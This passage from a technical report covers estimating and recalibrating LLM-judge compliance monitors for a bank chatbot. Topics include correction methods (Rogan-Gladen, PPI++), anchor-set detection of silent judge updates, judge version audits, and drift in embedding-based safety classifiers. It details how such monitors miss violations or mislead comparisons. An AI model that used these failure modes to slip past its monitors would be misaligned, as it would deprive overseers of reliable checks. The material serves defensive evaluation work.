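As long as J is positive, the generator with the higher flagged share also gets the higher corrected rate. Dividing by J widens the gap, here from 1.4 points to 1.75. If the flagged shares rank the generators wrongly, the correction keeps the wrong ranking and makes the difference look larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, derives the error in the corrected rate for B:

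$$\text{error} = \frac{\pi_B\,(Se_B - Se_A) - (1 - \pi_B)(Sp_B - Sp_A)}{J_A}$$

In the example, this is 0.10 × (−0.3)/0.8, or −3.75 points. Specificity matters much more than sensitivity when violations are rare, because the formula weights changes in specificity by the share of compliant answers. If the judge's specificity were 0.88 on B instead of 0.90, B's corrected rate would be 2.25 points too high. Sensitivity would have to change by 18 points to cause an error of that size. Measuring a specificity of 0.9 to within 2 points takes about 860 labelled compliant answers.

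An equal J on both generators doesn't rule out this error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but on average it flags 46% of one system's responses and 60% of the other's. Those figures imply a J of 0.6 for both, but the judge misses more harm from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. The paper also points to a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

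### A reversal in real data

In the test on MMLU-Pro exam questions described earlier, Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large as judges. Both judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler took labels from a third of the questions and tested on the rest.

The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were already in use and Gemma 3 were a possible replacement with no labels yet. The bank is in the same situation. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J in biology was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In mathematics, J was 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's.

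The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last two rows use PPI++, which the next part explains.

| Method, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
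| Rogan-Gladen, labels from both, twice as many in total | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, labels from both, same total | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| PPI++, labels from both, twice as many in total | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.53 widened the gap to 21.8 points, and the interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Mistral Large did even worse, with a shared correction of −33.0. The difference in J was a clear warning sign, since its interval excluded zero for Gemma 4 31B as well.

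In mathematics, there was no such warning, as the difference in J for Gemma 4 31B was only −0.03, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.08. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind Qwen when the two models were practically tied. The judge accepted 87.8% of Gemma 3's right answers and 91.9% of Qwen's. According to the error formula, that small gap in acceptance rates accounts for most of the error, about 5 points.

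The engineering results show why a report should give sensitivity and specificity separately. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the judge rejected 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a difference too large to be due to chance. The shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2 points.

### PPI++ and labels for each generator

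Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from human labels on the generator's own outputs and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. PPI++ is a version that adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(f_{new} - f_{lab})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of violations among the labelled outputs, $f_{lab}$ is the share of those same outputs that the judge flags, and $f_{new}$ is the share it flags among the unlabelled ones. Plain PPI sets $\lambda = 1$, which amounts to adding the verdicts' mean residual to the flagged share. PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled outputs, this is

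$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,J}{f(1-f)}$$

Suppose the bank labels 200 of generator B's answers and finds 24 violations, or 12%. The judge flags 17% of these answers but 15% of another 10,000, which suggests that violations are slightly overrepresented in the labelled sample. With the judge's true error rates on B's answers, $\lambda$ is about 0.35, and the estimate falls to 12 + 0.35 × (15 − 17) = 11.3%.

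A weak judge harms PPI++ much less than Rogan-Gladen. As J approaches zero, so does $\lambda$, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the labelled share. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, so its errors grow without limit. PPI++ also doesn't need the judge's error rates to match those on any other generator.

The drawback is that every new generator needs its own labels. Fiedler shows that the bank can't avoid new labeling by using PPI++ with labels from an old generator. For the estimate to be unbiased, $\lambda$ would have to be $1/J$, which reduces the formula to Rogan-Gladen.

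When a comparison starts from scratch, labeling each generator's outputs separately need not require more labels. In the mathematics test, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, and its interval contained the true difference. An operator that already has labels for its current generator saves money by reusing them but risks reversing the comparison.

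In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by about 9 points. Three of its four intervals across the two judges excluded the true difference. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates. The most likely explanation is an unlucky sample. With a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and in this single random split the gap between the models seems to have been larger on those questions than on the rest.

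### How much precision the judge adds

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that plain PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ is even more precise and reaches the theoretical limit on precision. In their simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

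They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes per pair served as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, wide enough at the upper end to cover almost every possible win rate.

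These results don't conflict with those of Lee and colleagues. Chen and colleagues drew the labelled and unlabelled outputs from the same pool, where PPI is valid and more precise. Lee and colleagues changed the base rate between the two sets, which makes PPI biased. The bank should use PPI++ if it has labels from the new generator. If it has none, it has to use Rogan-Gladen and assume that the judge's error rates are the same for the new generator.

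Even PPI++ helps little when the judge is poor. By a rough calculation, the 41 to 49 labels in the Chatbot Arena test would have given intervals about 0.25 wide on their own, so the judges seem to have added nothing. A good judge helps more, but the gain is limited when violations are rare. With sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a violation rate of 8%, PPI++ with 200 labels is about as precise as 300 labels alone. On generator B, where sensitivity is 0.6, it is about as precise as 240.

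Correcting each generator's violation rate separately often leaves it unclear which generator has the lower rate. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to two experimental conditions. The difference between them shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2, and the interval included zero.

### A regression tested on fourteen models

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tried to estimate rates for new generators without labelling their outputs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of them.

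Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so the task is similar to looking for rare violations. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with those rates has a J of about 0.2, which is too low for the Rogan-Gladen correction to work well.

The method fits all the generators and judges together. If a share $g_i$ of generator $i$'s feedback is valid, and judge $j$ accepts a share $a_j$ of valid feedback and rejects a share $r_j$ of invalid feedback, then the judge should accept this share of the generator's feedback:

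$$P_{ij} = g_i\,a_j + (1 - g_i)(1 - r_j)$$

Fourteen generators and fourteen judges give 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. The method searches for values of the unknowns that best reproduce the observed shares, with a penalty for departing from the values from the human labels. A new generator adds 14 observed shares but only one unknown, so the method can estimate its violation rate without new labels.

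Jain and colleagues tested the method on labelled generators that they had left out of the fit. When the fit used no human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one generator, the method did about as well as their best voting rule, which had a maximum error of 2.8 points. That rule counts feedback as invalid if at least four judges reject it. With labels for five generators, the method's error was 1.2 points.

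The last figure is less impressive than it looks. With five of the six labelled generators in the fit, only one remains for testing, so the "maximum" error is an average over six single tests. The generators were also similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% valid feedback and four of them between 92.8% and 93.5%. Averaging the five known rates would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error to 1.2 points, which is still large compared with the bank's 2-point difference between A and B.

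The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every generator, which didn't hold in Fiedler's biology test. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and defend it with their results. Adding judges doesn't make it safer if they miss the same mistakes, and all fourteen judges missed about a quarter of the invalid feedback. A new generator that made more of these mistakes would look better than it is.

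*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting a judge's bias depend on features such as response length and formatting. The method can then rank a new model that has no human comparisons, but the bias must still depend on those features in the same way for that model.

### What a comparison should report

Fiedler gives a checklist for reports based on language-model judges. Adapted to compliance, with some additions from the cases above, it asks for the following:

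1. **The uncorrected flagged share for each generator.** Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the correction. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, presents its uncorrected estimate as a main result and the Rogan-Gladen value as a check.
2. **The number of labels for each generator, how the evaluator drew them, and how many were violations.** A random sample of 200 answers from generator B would contain only about 20 violations. If the judge flagged 12 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 39% to 78%.
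3. **Sensitivity and specificity on each generator, with intervals.** The difference in J is a useful extra, but it can be zero when the flagged shares are misleading.
4. **The correction and the source of its error rates.** If they come from another generator, the report should justify reusing them.
5. **An interval for the difference between generators.** It should include the uncertainty from the labels as well as from the judged outputs. If both generators answered the same prompts, the calculation should keep each pair of answers together.
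6. **A conclusion no stronger than the interval allows.** If J is low or differs between generators, the right response is a weaker claim, not a search for the method with the most favourable result.

With 200 labels per generator and PPI++, the bank would get an interval of about 5 points either side of the estimated difference. The true difference is 2 points, so the bank couldn't tell which generator is better. It would need about 2,400 labels per generator to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

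## Deciding when to recalibrate

The evidence favors checking the calibration regularly but refitting only when a check fails or something relevant has changed. No study of compliance judges supports recalibrating at a fixed interval, such as monthly or quarterly.

### Is there a right interval?

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared scheduled updates with updates triggered by errors. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated a shopping chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 5, and the researchers updated its prompt instead of a calibration map. The schedule had six updates over 500 conversation turns. A triggered update happened when the average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a limit. The mix of conversations changed abruptly after turn 214. Triggered updates matched or beat the schedule in seven of eight settings.

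That result favours frequent updates as much as triggered ones. The best setting triggered an update when the average error over the last 20 turns exceeded 0.4 points, then needed 20 new ratings before it could trigger another. The average error over the whole run was 0.47 to 0.49, above that limit, so updates probably happened almost as often as they could. Every turn also came with an immediate human rating, which the bank couldn't afford. Just after the change, some updated prompts did worse than the original, perhaps because they had become too specialised in the earlier conversations.

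Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because hospitals use risk scores whose probabilities go out of date. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found weekly retraining best, but fortnightly and monthly retraining weren't significantly worse. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) predicted deaths after lung transplants. Adjusting the intercept every quarter lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.113, and adjusting it every two years lowered it to 0.114.

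Updating a model unnecessarily can worsen its calibration. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* where the event rate stayed constant, the updated models ended up further from perfect calibration than the model left alone. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney-injury model that its developers monitored for six years and updated only when monitoring showed that it needed updating. One retraining and two recalibrations gave better calibration than retraining every year.

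None of these intervals applies directly to a compliance judge. The hospital learns patients' outcomes as a matter of course, while the bank has to pay for each label, and its chatbot can change completely overnight.

Netflix tests its judges every week and retunes them if they fail. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes these judges, which check short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week at least three people review each of about 300 texts, and the majority label counts as correct. A judge passes if its score is no more than two standard deviations below the average individual reviewer's, both overall and on newly added titles. The judge stayed above this threshold throughout a five-week test, so the retuning process has not yet been used on live drift.

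If the bank used this test, it would also need to compare the calibration map's predictions with the labels. Netflix measures how many bad texts the judge rejects, how many good ones it passes, and whether its reasons match the reviewers' reasons. When only the base rate changes, all three measures can stay the same while the map becomes wrong.

### What each event requires

A calibration map depends on a set of outputs, the human labels for them and the judge's scores. Different events make different parts out of date, and the operator has to replace only the affected part.

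| Event | What is out of date | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | The outputs | Label a random sample of its outputs, test the old map on them, and update the map if it fails |
| New domain or language | The outputs | Label a sample from the new domain or language, and fit a separate map if the old one fails |
| Changed rule | The labels, and the scores if the judge's prompt changes too | Relabel the stored outputs under the new rule, rescore them and refit |
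| Changed judge prompt | The scores | Rescore the stored labelled outputs and refit |
| New judge version | The scores | Audit the new version, rescore the stored labelled outputs and refit |
| Gradual change in traffic | The outputs | Label a small random sample at regular intervals, because nothing announces this event |

Changing the judge takes the least human work, because the stored outputs and the rule stay the same and the old labels are still correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that practitioner guides already recommend rerunning an evaluation on the same labelled data when the judge changes. Changing the generator takes more work, because the existing labels are for text that the old generator wrote.

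How much people need to reread after a rule changes depends on whether the rule became stricter or looser. If the bank's lawyers only tighten the rule, every old violation is still a violation, so people need to reread only the compliant answers. If the lawyers relax it, people need to reread only the violations.

Some companies already recheck their judges after specific events. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system whose developers collect expert labels on recent outputs at each major version update. They compare these labels with the judge's verdicts and train the judge further if it has become substantially worse. The report gives no figures on how well this works.

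### Watching the judge with an anchor set

A change of generator is planned, but a judge accessed through a commercial API can change without notice. Scores on live outputs don't show which of the two has changed. Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the share of texts that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the generator has got worse, but a stricter judge would cause the same fall.

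Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these cases apart with two monitors. The main monitor follows the quality of live outputs. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm when quality by the stronger judge's standard falls clearly below its starting level. The other monitor checks the stronger judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs, the anchor set. In Li's main tests it had 200 outputs.
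2. The judge scores all the anchors, and the operator records the average gap between score and label.
3. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. In the main tests this happened once for every five live outputs.
4. After each rescoring, the operator updates a running total of the evidence that the gap has changed.
5. When the total reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

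The running total works like a gambler's money. Let $s_i$ be the current judge's score for the $i$-th anchor drawn and $y_i$ its human label. Li rescales the gap to lie between 0 and 1:

$$d_i = \frac{s_i - y_i + 1}{2}$$

With $d_0$ as the average gap at the start, the total $E$ begins at 1 and changes by

$$E_i = E_{i-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(d_0 - d_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier gaps, and a cap keeps the total from becoming negative. This total grows when the judge's scores have fallen relative to the labels. A second total, with the sign reversed, grows when the scores have risen.

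If the judge hasn't changed, each factor is 1 on average, so the bets are fair. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, never risking more than they have, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long they play. With two totals and a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. That limit holds even if the operator checks after every anchor. Li's judges gave four or five ratings per output, which required more totals and a higher threshold.

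Suppose the bank's judge starts with an average gap of zero, so $d_0$ is 0.5, and an update lowers its scores by 0.10. If every rescored anchor had a $d$ of 0.45 and the bet stayed at 1, the total would grow by 5% with each one and pass 20 after 62 anchors. At one anchor per five answers, that takes 310 answers. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth.

The rule for assigning blame uses a waiting period:

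- If the anchors raise an alarm and the main monitor doesn't, the judge has changed.
- If both raise an alarm, the rule blames the judge, unless the anchors' alarm came after the waiting period that follows the main alarm.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet throughout the waiting period, the rule blames the system, meaning the generator and everything around it.

The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live outputs, which can set off the main alarm first. When both the judge and the system have changed, the rule reports only the change in the judge. The operator can't trust the main alarm until the judge is working properly again.

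### How well the monitor worked

Li tested the method on quality ratings, not rule compliance. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 of 1,200 outputs. The monitor detected this silent update in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated assistant answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on a collection of summaries.

Li also ran two other methods on the same rescored anchors. A rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, compares recent gaps with the starting gap at the 5% level after every anchor. The Page-Hinkley test is an older method for detecting changes, and Li set its threshold on streams where nothing had changed. In each table cell, the first figure is for the assistant answers and the second is for the summaries.

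| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Caught the silent update |
|---|---|---|
| Li's running total | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |

The 97% corresponds to 58 of 60 runs. The other two probably had false alarms before the update. The rolling z-test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams because it was repeated after each of about 240 anchors, and each repetition could produce a false alarm.

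Detection was slow. The median delay on the assistant answers was 498 outputs, or about 100 rescored anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the update in 4 of 60 runs.

The cause of a drop in scores was harder to identify when the judge became stricter. Li gave the same judge a harsher prompt and ran 120 streams of assistant answers, half of which also contained a real drop in quality. With a waiting period of 50 outputs, the rule wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 streams. Waiting for 300 outputs reduced this to 10. The silent update couldn't cause this error because the newer judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

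The bank could probably detect changes faster than this by comparing each anchor's new score with its own old score. Li compares each gap with the average for the whole anchor set, so differences between anchors add noise that the anchor-by-anchor comparison would remove. Li puts one call to the stronger judge at about 0.16 cents, so rescoring all 200 anchors daily would cost about 31 cents a day. The bank would first have to score the anchors several times with the unchanged judge to learn how much the scores vary by chance.

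### What frozen anchors can't reveal

A frozen anchor set can reveal only a change in the judge, because a new generator doesn't alter the stored texts or their labels. Li's rule for assigning blame depends on this, but it also means the anchors can't show whether a new generator has broken the calibration.

Generator B from the previous section breaks the rule more often than generator A, but the judge flags fewer of its answers. If the bank replaces A with B, every anchor keeps its old score, and the main monitor raises no alarm because the judge is flagging fewer answers. Only fresh labels on B's own answers can reveal that violations have become more common.

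The anchors also can't reveal a change in the judge that affects only text of a kind they don't include. Li gives the example of a judge that changes only on items with a lot of code. An anchor set of an old chatbot's answers has a similar weakness, so after each change of generator the bank should include some labelled answers from the new one. If the rule changes, the anchors' labels go out of date, as do all the others.

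### Replacing the judge on purpose

When the bank chooses to upgrade its judge, it can test the new version before relying on it, since a newer version may not be better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Both gains came in the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the 4-billion version. No step between MiniMax releases made a significant difference.

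Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. Two versions with equal accuracy can give very different scores, so the bank would need to refit its calibration map even if an upgrade leaves accuracy unchanged.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguished three ways a version change can go wrong.

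| Problem | Sign | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | Scores shift up or down, but the order largely holds | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Recalibrate |
| Changed order | Many proposals change places | Gemma 3 to 4 | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Lost resolution | Most proposals get the same score | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new judge |

The new Qwen scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than its predecessor did. The new Gemma scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than its predecessor did, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores to the new scale.

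The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. The same version distinguished good code from bad without trouble in code review, so the bank should test a new judge on the kind of text the bank needs scored, using the bank's own prompt.

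The audit that Zhang and Yang propose takes about 200 judge calls. It uses a few dozen labelled anchors, chosen to include clearly good and clearly flawed examples, and asks three questions in order:

1. Does one value account for more than half the scores, or do good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations on average? If so, the operator shouldn't use the new judge.
2. Do the two versions agree with each other on the order of the anchors less well than each agrees with itself on a second run? If so, old and new scores aren't comparable, and the operator should rescore or keep the old judge.
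3. Do the versions fall on different sides of the decision threshold for more than 10% of the anchors? If so, the operator should recalibrate.

The second question may be too strict to be useful. All three open models would fail it, including Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a moved origin. The step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, one of two later pairs on which they tried the audit, would also fail. They recommended recalibration for that pair based only on the fixed thresholds in the other two questions.

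A small anchor set can also understate or overstate a change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors but on about 33% of a larger set of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the shift. Zhang and Yang find that about 24 well-chosen anchors are enough to recognise a healthy judge, but they recommend a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

The bank would need to adapt the first question. A good compliance judge may score nearly all compliant answers close to 0, so half the anchors can share one value even if the judge is working properly. The difference in scores between violations and compliant answers is a better test.

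Because the bank has labelled answers, it can rescore them and fit a new map directly to the labels, which works even if the new scores rank the answers differently. An operator without labels can only translate old scores into new ones. The bank still has to rescore last year's answers to compare this year's scores with last year's.

### Classifiers that read another model's embeddings

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input rather than text. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. When the developer updates that model, the same text gets different numbers, and a classifier trained on the old ones may no longer work.

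Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models, then distorted the embeddings with increasing amounts of noise. AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers had confidence above 0.8 in 72% of their errors. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

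The drift in this study is artificial, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The drift may also be larger than they report. They describe the noise that broke the classifiers as a rotation of about one degree, but by their formula for random noise, the same setting would rotate an 896-dimensional embedding by about 30 degrees. The study therefore doesn't show that a minor update would break a classifier, but it supports their advice to check such classifiers on labelled data at every model update, because confidence can stay high after accuracy has collapsed.

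The problem affects the bank only if its detector uses the chatbot's own embeddings. Replacing the chatbot would then change both the generator and the detector's input, so the bank would have to retrain the detector as well as label new answers. Using a separate judge that reads the finished text avoids having to retrain.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Once fresh labels show that a map is wrong, the bank has to decide how much of it to change. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a tested rule for this from clinical research, the closed testing procedure. Its four options, from simplest to most complex, are to keep the model, change its intercept, change its intercept and slope, or refit it completely. The rule is to use the simplest option that doesn't fit the new labels significantly worse than a complete refit.

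A Platt map has only an intercept and a slope, so the last two options are the same and the bank needs at most two tests. For each test, the bank multiplies the difference in average log loss by twice the number of labels and compares the result with a fixed value.

Suppose the bank has replaced generator A with B and labelled 200 of B's answers. The judge flagged 30 of them, of which 12 are violations, and passed 170, of which 8 are violations. The map fitted on A gives flagged answers a violation probability of 0.44 and passed answers 0.01.

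| Map | Flagged answers | Passed answers | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old map | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.295 |
| New intercept | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.288 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.262 |

1. The old map against the complete refit gives 2 × 200 × (0.295 − 0.262), or about 13. This is above 5.99, the 5% limit for two extra parameters, so the old map has to change.
2. The new intercept alone against the complete refit gives about 10. This is above 3.84, the limit for one extra parameter, so the bank should change the slope as well.

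The mean-residual test would not have rejected the old map, because the map predicts about 15 violations and the labellers found 20, a difference that chance could explain. The map fails on the answers the judge passed, where it predicts fewer than 2 violations and the labellers found 8. Changing only the intercept would have made the probability for flagged answers less accurate.

Clinical studies support simple updates when labels are scarce. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) applied a risk score from a 2015 survey of US students to four later surveys. With 250 new labels, adjusting the intercept beat refitting the whole score in all 50 repetitions. Close calibration took many more labels; with 1,000, the adjusted score met the researchers' standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions.

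Schnellinger and colleagues also tested the closed testing procedure. With quarterly updates it made 12 changes instead of 24, but its Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.113 for always adjusting the intercept. A complete refit every quarter scored 0.118, no better than never updating. Their model had 15 parameters, and there were about 60 deaths per quarter to fit them on. A Platt map has only two parameters, so refitting is less risky for the bank. With fewer than about 20 violations, though, the bank should still change only the intercept.

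### A worked year

The table shows a possible one-year schedule for the bank's chatbot. All the label counts are illustrative, and the last column shows how many answers people have to read.

| When | Event | What the bank does | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The chatbot and judge go live | Labels 600 answers, with extra ones from the higher score ranges, fits a Platt map and uses 200 of the answers as anchors | 600 |
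| February to December | No particular event | Labels 50 random answers a month, tests the map every quarter and rescores the anchors every day | 550 |
| March | The anchors' scores move because the provider has updated the judge | Audits the new version, rescores the stored answers and refits the map | 0 |
| June | A new chatbot replaces the old one | Labels 200 of its answers, tests the old map and makes the smallest adequate update | 200 |
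| September | The lawyers tighten the rule | Rereads the new chatbot's compliant answers, changes the judge's prompt, rescores and refits | 315 |
| November | The bank launches in Spanish | Labels 300 Spanish answers, tests the English map on them and fits a separate one if it fails | 300 |
| **Total** | | | **1,965** |

In March the bank needs no new labels, and rescoring the 650 stored answers costs about a dollar at Li's prices. In June the anchors don't help, so the bank must pay for 200 labels. It can collect most of them before launch by having the new chatbot answer recent customer questions without showing customers the answers. The monthly samples will then show whether live answers are similar to those labeled before launch.

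By September, people have labelled 350 of the new chatbot's answers, 200 in June and 50 in each of the next three months. Answers already labelled as violations remain violations under the tighter rule, so if they make up 10% of the total, the other 315 need a second reading.

The monthly sample covers changes that nobody announces, such as customers asking more risky questions. With four tests a year, the bank should use a stricter significance threshold of 1.25% for each. A full quarter's 150 labels would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 6 percentage points, if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.22. That is a large error when the violation rate is 8%, so the bank should also pool labels over several quarters to detect smaller errors, as long as the chatbot, judge and rule stay the same.

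Between an event and the refit, the bank has no reliable probabilities for the affected answers. For a planned change, it can keep the old chatbot or judge running until the new map is ready. In March it can do this only if the provider still offers the old version. Otherwise, it should send more answers to human reviewers until it has refitted the map.
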